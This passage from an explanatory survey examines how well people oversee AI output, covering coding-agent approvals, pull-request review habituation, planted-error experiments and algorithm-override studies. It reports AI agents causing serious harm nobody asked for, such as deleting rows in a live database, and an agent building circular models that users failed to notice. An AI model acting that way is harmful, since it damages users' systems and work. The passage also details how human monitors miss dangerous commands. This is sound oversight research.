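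A rejected plan also means something different from a rejected command. The plan describes what the agent intends to build, and the user is the authority on whether they want it. Reading a plan takes much less time than undoing an hour of work in the wrong direction, so users have more reason to check it carefully. Some users probably reject a sound plan to add a detail they had forgotten. In the formula, plans may therefore have both a higher detection rate and a higher needless-change rate than commands, so the 39 percent rejection rate does not show that 39 percent of plans were bad.

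The people may differ too, since those who ask an agent for a plan before it starts are perhaps more careful than average. A fairer test would compare the same users' responses to commands and plans within the same sessions.

Anthropic also checked sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database. It found such harm in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This suggests that users approve some damaging commands. But people may keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, and flagged sessions are not typical, so we can't tell from these percentages how much of the difference is due to inattention.

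### Approving finished changes

Pull requests let reviewers judge finished work, but not all of them get reviewed. In a sample of public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that over half of agents' pull requests initially had no review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12 percent, close to the 14 percent for human work. Some reviewers are themselves AI agents, according to research by Duma and colleagues summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

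In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether individual reviewers become more lenient. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth. The row for comments without a verdict is what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes.

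| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments fell by 22 percent. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, because it averages over the whole trend. Of the 400 reviewers, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

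To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of agents' changes and 37.8 percent of human ones. General leniency would have raised both rates, but by June the human rate had fallen to 29.1 percent, and reviewers approved agents' changes about 10 points more often than human ones.

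But maintainers may have begun giving the easy changes to agents and the hard ones to people, which would also raise one rate and lower the other. The typical pull request by an agent did not get smaller, but a long change can still be easy to review. The comparison also covers reviewers as a group. Only 26 people had reviewed enough of the agents' code in both periods to compare each person's earlier and later reviews.

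Yu and colleagues consider three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust. They may have been overloaded, so they took longer to get to changes and then approved them. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less because they had already approved so much.

The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog. But longer waits were barely associated with approval, so a backlog alone probably doesn't explain the trend. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while reviewers with stable rates commented about as much as before. If the cause were justified trust, they argue, reviewers would have approved more but inspected just as thoroughly.

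However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code. Reviewers comment mostly to point out problems. If the code improves, a reviewer who reads every line will find fewer problems, comment less and approve more. Justified trust and habituation would therefore produce much the same pattern. Counting comments only on approved changes would be more informative, and counting defects found later would be better still.

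Other checks provide weak evidence that the reviewers changed. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, so improvement in a single agent is unlikely to be the cause. But the four main agents all received updates in 2025 and could have improved together. When the researchers used both a person's number of past reviews and the date to predict approval, the number of past reviews mattered more. However, both increase together for every reviewer, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate their effects well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

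*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up study, looked for habituation in the same reviewers' comments. It analysed 10,104 comments for variety of vocabulary, information per word, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked for something. None of the four measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth a reviewer wrote and 17.5 in the last tenth.

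Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were as specific as before. This is some evidence against habituation, because reviewers who had generally stopped paying attention would probably have written vaguer comments. Habituation is still possible, since a reviewer might approve most changes without reading them carefully and still read a few properly.

The follow-up did find that each reviewer's later comments differed in content and style from the earlier ones by more than chance would suggest, but the differences had no common direction. Some of the difference may come from reviewers moving between projects or topics, since comments written around the same time often concern the same work. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how often comments referred to specific code, so vaguer comments probably would not have given early warning of careless approval.

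### Corrections from a simulated user

In all these logs, the people and the tasks change along with the AI. With a simulated user, researchers can hold both nearly constant. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare agents by how much correction they need. It draws on 11,260 recorded sessions to rebuild 109 programming tasks that new agents can attempt, 48 of which come from SWE-chat.

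A language model plays the original user. After each of the agent's turns, it receives a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or stays silent. It works from an analysis of what the original user wanted in the recorded session and what prompted each message. For example, if the original user complained about a missing test, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also leaves the test out.

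Another program then labels the simulated user's messages. An explicit correction counts as 1, and a nudge, which only hints at a problem, counts as 0.2, so a run with two corrections and three nudges scores 2.6. New requirements and genuine questions don't count. Leaving out new requirements avoids one weakness of the SWE-chat figures, which treat a change of requirements as an objection.

Separately, a language model scores the finished code against a fixed list of goals for the task. A run succeeds if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1. Each of seven models attempted every task twice.

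| Model | Successful runs | Average correction score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Across the seven models, the correlation between success and corrections is −0.92, far stronger than anything in the logs of real users. But it depends heavily on the extremes, and weakens to about −0.81 without MiniMax-2.7. Among the four models ranked second to fifth, the more successful ones needed more correction, though the differences are tiny. The correction score separates the best model from the weakest but can't rank the ones in between.

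Language models also made both judgements, using goals taken from the same recorded sessions. If both rest on the same mistaken idea of what the user wanted, they will agree with each other more than a real user's complaints would agree with the real quality of the code. The success scores have other faults. The code from the original sessions passed in only 78 percent of the tasks where it was available, partly because finished code can't satisfy goals that concerned the conversation, such as answering a follow-up question.

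The correlation also compares models by their averages over all tasks. Finding the limits of one model's competence would require comparing the tasks on which it was corrected often with those on which it was corrected rarely. A model could need frequent correction on tasks it eventually completes and fail on others without being corrected, and its average score would not show this.

Four annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the simulated user can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit or delete code, or look at the screen, and SWE-chat's users often did such things. It also considers every turn without getting tired or busy, so it may object to faults that a real user would let through.

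## Experiments in which the errors are known

Logs of real work record what reviewers changed, but rarely which drafts were wrong. Researchers know which drafts are wrong when they plant the errors themselves or choose tasks that the AI gets wrong. Most of their experiments report how many errors people catch, but not how often people needlessly change correct work.

### Consultants with a misleading AI

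Dell'Acqua and colleagues based the idea of the jagged frontier on an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first described in a 2023 working paper. They randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Eighteen tasks, mostly about developing and marketing a product, were within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more of these tasks and worked about 25 percent faster than those without it. Graders rated their work about 32 percent higher, according to the D^3 Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

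The researchers chose one further task because it was beyond GPT-4. Consultants had to answer a question about brand strategy using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants got the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those who used GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also received the introduction to prompting.

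Most consultants could therefore do the task, yet a net 14 to 25 in every 100 got it wrong because they had the AI. Being able to do a task is evidently not enough to spot a plausible wrong answer to it. These figures aren't detection rates, though, since a consultant with GPT-4 could reach the right answer without looking at the AI's. A current model might well solve the case, but people would presumably have the same trouble with the errors it does make.

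### Four faulty replies among eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured error detection directly, in a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 AI drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes these four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in a reply about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

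In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90 percent said the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent said they were safe to use.

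Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65 percent left each error in, at least 20 percent must have edited the draft and still sent the error to the patient. That is more than a third of those who edited. In a hospital's log, these edits would look like successful review because the physicians had changed bad drafts. If any change counted as detecting the error, the physicians' detection rate would be 55 to 65 percent, but they corrected only about a third of the errors.

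### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An AI can also get worse while people are using it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants first read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves and made them less reliable after every ten recordings.

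| Recordings | AI correct | Participants correct after seeing its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Over 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 21–30 | 50% | Over 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

Because every recommendation in the last set was wrong, the participants' 58 percent accuracy there is also their detection rate. That is higher than in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

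Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed this. Yet their choices changed. In the first set, 90 of every 100 recommendations were right and the participants gave about 81 right answers, so they accepted between about 71 recommendations (if they overrode all ten wrong ones) and 91 (if they overrode none). In the last set they accepted 42 of every 100.

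The acceptance rate therefore fell by at least 29 percentage points, although most participants reported nothing unusual. This is some of the best evidence that acceptance can reveal a failing AI. However, the acceptance rate is a poor measure of how badly the AI is failing, since participants still accepted 42 percent of the advice when all of it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, they rejected between 10 and 21 percent of the correct recommendations in the first set.

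### Forming a view first

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half the participants classify each recording twice, once before seeing the AI's recommendation and once after. The other half saw the recommendation first.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last set, participants who did so were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. By a rough calculation, the gap is 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but it does not support forming a view first as a remedy.

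Participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so in the last set some people must have replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led people to blame themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

The trial has several weaknesses. All 48 participants were described as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone went through the four sets in the same order. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a further clue that something was wrong, so they can't tell how much of the result came from the mismatch.

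### One dangerous command per session

Each of Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers faced one planted error, a clearly dangerous command that replaced one of the coding agent's ordinary permission requests partway through the session. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

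The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Given the size of the group, the overall rate is accurate to within about two percentage points for testers of this kind.

Habituation would produce this fall, and the fall is better evidence of it than the rising approval rates in real code review. Those rates may have risen because the agents' work improved, whereas the planted commands were dangerous whenever they appeared. Part of the fall could still come from differences between testers, if those who got through 50 requests had clicked fastest from the start.

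The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study needed medical knowledge to see what was wrong with the reply about the child. Anthropic's testers only had to read a command whose danger was meant to be obvious, so most of the misses probably happened because testers didn't read it.

### How much expertise helps

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, so even they rated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

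*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a smaller gap. Clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI was right and 40.0 percent when it was wrong.

Experts can make more kinds of mistakes when they draft a longer piece of work with an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Five were data scientists and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. The data did not show who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute.

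Without human intervention, the agent tended to make a circular model. For example, it might label people as likely to leave if they worked long evenings, then train a model to predict that label from their evening hours. Such a model can be over 90 percent accurate without having learned anything about who leaves.

Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 people noticed, although four of them were experts by their self-reported experience. Only two participants in the whole study, both experienced data scientists, spotted or deliberately avoided the problem. Two others had the agent check its own work and completed everything the task asked for, but the flaw remained.

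Experts understood their models better on average, but three of the eight scored zero on questions about what they had built. Those three had left most of the work to the agent. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in the result (correlation 0.68), but graders did not rate their work more highly.

### Errors on the page and errors behind it

Ma and colleagues also tested how well people detect flaws without the agent. Participants edited an AI's plan for studying how employees use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, then wrote a critique of a finished analysis. The researchers had planted eight flaws, five of them in both documents. The table shows how many of 20 people raised each flaw.

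| Planted flaw | In the plan | In the analysis | In either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used Copilot | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Measures use in only one way | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Presents correlations to managers as a bar chart | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stretches the chart's axis so that tiny differences look large | – | 3 | 3 |
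| Describes steps that the code doesn't carry out | – | 0 | 0 |
| Never states that the correlations were almost zero | – | 0 | 0 |

A knowledgeable reader can find the first five flaws in the text itself, but must compare the text or the chart with the code and numbers behind it to find the other three. In the finished analysis, participants caught the first five in 28 of 100 opportunities and the other three in 3 of 60 (5 percent).

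Suppose an agent makes visible mistakes in 100 of 1,000 sales reports and hidden mistakes in 100 of 1,000 cost reports. At these detection rates, reviewers would object to 28 sales reports and 5 cost reports. Judging by their objections, the agent would seem more than five times as reliable on costs, although it makes mistakes equally often in both kinds of report.

Participants also caught the five shared flaws more often in the plan (39 of 100 possible cases) than in the analysis (28 of 100). That fits the behaviour of Claude Code users, who reject plans much more often than single commands. But everyone edited the plan first, and some may not have bothered to repeat an objection they had already made.

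### Omissions

The last flaw in the table is an omission, and there is good reason to expect reviewers to miss omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a citation to check that it is real, but nothing in the draft points to a binding precedent the AI left out. To find it, the lawyer has to repeat the research the AI was supposed to do.

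If people do miss omissions more often, their edits will hide the most common fault of some AI systems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86.3 percent of all errors.

The direct evidence on people is mixed. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors such as the misspelled medicine. One possible reason is that a patient's message is short, so a physician who reads that a child has certain symptoms can see that the draft ignores them. The record of a whole consultation or the case law of a state is much harder to hold in mind. The physicians also caught so few errors of any sort that a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

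The software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for a self-help site meant to reduce requests for IT support. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits instead of by the drop in requests. When AI had polished the writing, reviewers were 22 percent less likely to flag the missing plan and 15 percent less likely to flag the poor measure of success. The difference was small, but the omission was the flaw more affected, as expected. Reviewers of the polished version also spent 62 percent more time on it, so the length of a review doesn't prove that it was careful. Labelling the polished text as an early draft removed almost all of the effect.

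Having another AI check the draft doesn't yet solve the problem of omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Fox and colleagues got better results on clinical notes by having the AI list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. But their most sensitive method still flagged only 36.9 percent of the notes that had something missing.

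A person could do the same by deciding what a reply must contain before opening the draft. The heart-sound trial doesn't rule out that this would help, because its participants committed only to "normal" or "abnormal", which gave them nothing to check for completeness.

Reviewers are much better at catching mistakes that stand out in the text. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes and dictation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Misheard words are easier to spot because they often make a sentence read oddly, unlike fluent but mistaken advice about a stomach virus.

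### A measured rate in the acceptance formula

These detection rates can replace the invented ones in the acceptance formula. Biro and colleagues' physicians corrected about a third of the errors, so *h* is 0.33 if accepting a draft means leaving its medical content alone. Suppose again that doctors accept 90 percent of drafts and needlessly change 2 percent of the adequate ones. The share of adequate drafts is then

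*q* = (0.90 + 0.33 − 1) / (0.33 − 0.02) ≈ 0.74

Out of 1,000 drafts, the doctors accept 727 of the 742 adequate ones and 173 of the 258 inadequate ones. About 19 percent of the drafts they accept are therefore inadequate, although someone who saw only the 90 percent acceptance rate might conclude that the AI is nearly always right.

The answer still depends heavily on the needless-change rate *f*. If doctors needlessly change 5 percent of adequate drafts, *q* rises to 0.82, and at 10 percent it reaches 1. A rate of 10 percent is plausible, because participants in the heart-sound trial rejected at least about that share of correct recommendations in the first set. A hospital that measured only how many errors its doctors catch could therefore conclude that a quarter of the drafts are bad, that none are, or anything in between. Biro and colleagues' design could be used to measure *f*, because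 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. An expert would have to judge which of the physicians' edits to those drafts changed the medical content without good reason.

When errors are very rare, even a refusal is weak evidence of one. Suppose one in 1,000 commands from a coding agent is dangerous, and users stop 13.6 percent of those, as Anthropic's testers did. Users of Claude Code refuse about 30 requests in every 1,000, so fewer than one in 200 refusals would involve a dangerous command.

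### Would reviewers do the same at work?

Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than one would hope to find in practice. They affected 4 of Biro and colleagues' 18 drafts and 12 of the last 40 mammograms. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, as the students searching for Ts did, so reviewers at work may catch an even smaller share. Anthropic's testers had the lowest overall detection rate, and their experiment had the rarest errors, but it also differed from the others in many other ways, so this is only weak support.

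Reviewers may learn from experience. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI was 96 percent accurate, and Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. A radiologist whose software at work was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would presumably become suspicious within a few weeks, especially if later tests revealed the mistakes.

Nobody was at risk in the simulations, which probably made people less careful. A programmer whose own database is at stake has a better reason to read a command than a tester does. But Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, and people usually take more care when somebody is watching. Clinicians also face fatigue, interruptions and time pressure, which Schlicker and colleagues expect to make supervision harder. The direction of the overall bias is unclear, and it may well differ between a tired doctor with 40 messages to answer and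 a programmer working on a live system.

Several of the samples are small. If 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate for similar physicians could be from about 18 to 57 percent. The small number of errors is a more serious limitation, because recruiting more physicians would not fix it. Four faulty drafts can't represent everything that can go wrong in a reply to a patient. Anthropic's large sample has the same weakness, since it gives a precise rate for stopping blatantly dangerous commands but no rate for spotting a subtle bug.

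Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research papers with contradictions inserted by a language model. Human raters judged that 34 percent of a sample of these contradictions did not fit the neighbouring sentences, and the AI reviewers did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones. If the same is true of people, experiments with planted errors overstate how many errors human reviewers catch. The circular models in Ma and colleagues' study were not planted, although the researchers had chosen a task that reliably produced them. People missed nearly all of those too.

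Natural omissions are particularly hard to imitate. Fox and colleagues tried to remove single facts completely from clinical notes and failed in 44 percent of attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In real notes, a finding may be missing from the examination section even though the summary relies on it. Omissions of this kind were the hardest for the study's AI checkers to detect, and a doctor who sees the finding in the summary may assume the rest of the note is complete.

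## Overrides whose results are known

Besides planting errors, researchers can find out whether a reviewer was right by waiting for the outcome, such as whether a product sells or a released defendant returns to court. Most research that compares overrides with outcomes concerns forecasts, risk scores and warnings, not drafts, and the tools are generally much older than today's language models. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to current AI, but researchers could use the same methods to study drafts.

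### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies often use software to forecast the sales of each product, and planners then raise or lower some of the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. Planners were much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it.

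An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. The table gives errors as shares of actual sales. An adjustment goes in the wrong direction if, for example, a planner raises a forecast that is already too high.

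| Planners' choice | Forecasts | Median error of the software | Median error after adjustment | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers: left alone | 3,174 | 13.6% | – | – |
| Manufacturers: raised | 4,013 | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers: lowered | 3,392 | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer: left alone | 50,427 | 13.5% | – | – |
| Retailer: raised | 3,049 | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
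| Retailer: lowered | 2,409 | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

The software's typical forecast was worse where planners changed it than where they left it alone, so planners tended to step in where the software was weak. This was true even of the retailer's upward adjustments, which doubled the median error. The software's forecasts for those products were too high about as often as too low, so the planners had apparently picked out products that were hard to forecast without knowing which way the forecasts were wrong.

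Planners also missed some of the worst forecasts. At the manufacturers, the mean error was 60.5 percent for forecasts that planners left alone, compared with 29.1 percent for those they raised and 46.9 percent for those they lowered. The median error of the untouched forecasts was low, so a minority with very large errors must have raised the mean.

The manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 74 percent of their larger upward adjustments but only 55 percent of the smaller ones. Fildes and colleagues assume that planners make large changes only when they trust their information. The size of a change may be a worse guide for text, as the translation with the missing "not" showed.

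### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from official records. Because of a software fault, some facts reached the model as zeros, so the score was sometimes wrong.

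De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores workers should have seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. The fault put errors into real work, which would have been unethical to do on purpose.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same score equally often. The investigations mostly supported their choices. The county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

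Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. For the highest risks, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Workers declined 43 percent of the investigations that had received this label by mistake, only somewhat more than the 34 percent they declined among all investigations with the label. Some overrides of correctly assigned labels may also have been right, because workers had to consider other things besides the score.

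De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. The workers had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. A new employee who had always worked with the score might be less able to notice a wrong one.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The county opened cases only for families it had investigated, so its records don't show which of the other families also needed help. This is the selective labels problem, which arises when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Bail is a standard example, because the court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

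Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 88 and detains 12. The court later learns that 15 of the 88 missed a hearing, but it can't learn how many of the 12 would have missed one. Anywhere from none to all of the 12 overrides could have been mistakes. The 88 are a poor guide to the 12, because the judge presumably detained the people who seemed least likely to return.

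The same problem arises when a doctor discards the AI's draft. The patient receives the doctor's own reply, so nobody learns what would have happened with the AI's.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers have this problem too, because they never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, therefore compared managers with one another. They studied 15 firms hiring for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone. With the test in place, 445 managers hired 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

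A manager makes an exception by hiring one applicant while another with a better colour is not hired. Hoffman and colleagues counted these pairs and divided by the largest number possible. Suppose 10 green and 5 yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of eight greens, which makes eight pairs. Hiring three yellows would have made 3 × 10 = 30 pairs, so the exception rate is 8/30, or 27 percent. The average exception rate across all groups of applicants was 22 percent.

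Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test hired workers who left sooner. They did not find that these workers produced more per hour in the firms that supplied such figures. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes. The test was useful, since workers stayed about 25 percent longer after firms introduced it.

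The main weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. If all the green applicants turned the job down, hiring a yellow one looked like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. A manager may also have made exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak. Comparing managers at the same location reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

### Judges and bail

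Bail courts can come closer to a random experiment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases from a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The 62 judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge handled a case. An algorithm recommended detaining the 16 percent of defendants with the highest risk scores and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

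By a rough calculation, more than half of these overrides were detentions, whose outcomes are unknown. But judges are randomly assigned, so they see similar defendants, and the people a lenient judge releases provide evidence about those a strict judge detains.

Suppose the algorithm would release every defendant below a certain score. One judge releases 80 percent of these defendants, and 14 percent of those released miss a hearing or get arrested again. For another judge, who releases 90 percent, the figure is 16 percent. A straight line through these two points reaches 18 percent at a release rate of 100 percent, which is the estimated failure rate if the court followed the algorithm for the whole group.

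Angelova and colleagues used such estimates to compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85 percent of defendants with a rule that releases the 85 percent with the lowest scores. This way, a judge didn't count as worse at predicting just for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

By this test, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points.

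Random assignment solves the selective labels problem only partly. If no judge releases everyone in a group, researchers have to extrapolate to estimate what would happen if everyone were released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got similar results. Without random assignment, their data would have been consistent with any share of worse-performing judges from 0 to 98 percent.

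Some of the apparent overrides may not have been deliberate, because the study counts defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained even if the judge expected them to pay. The study also relies on the judges' narrow legal task, which is to release most people while limiting missed hearings and new arrests. But a doctor who edits a reply wants it to be correct, kind and short, and no single outcome measures all of that.

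How often judges follow an algorithm also depends on factors unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and the failure rate hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice can expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

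### Drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts. In many of the studies, experts checked patients' records to decide whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29 to 100 percent, and varied widely even for the same type of alert.

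| Type of alert | Share of overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Risk for older patients | 14–57% |

The same override rate can therefore accompany very different results. Two of the studies covered drug-interaction alerts for outpatients from 2009 to 2011, and doctors overrode 60 percent of the alerts in each. Experts judged 12 percent of the overrides appropriate in one study and 68 percent in the other. The second study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, had screened out many unimportant alerts and judged only overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Differences in the experts' criteria could also explain part of the gap.

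Some evidence suggests that experts' verdicts reflect real risks, although a verdict is not itself an outcome. Five of the 23 studies also looked for harm from the drugs, and all five found more harm associated with inappropriate overrides.

An override can be appropriate even when the alert is correct. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. In the first case, the alert may be correct, but the doctor has a plan for managing the risk.

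Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, checked whether the alerts doctors accepted were better than those they overrode. They reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, of which the software's log recorded 200 as overridden and 182 as accepted. Experts considered only 7.0 percent of the overridden alerts and 7.7 percent of the accepted ones relevant to the patient, so the logged responses were practically useless for telling good alerts from bad ones.

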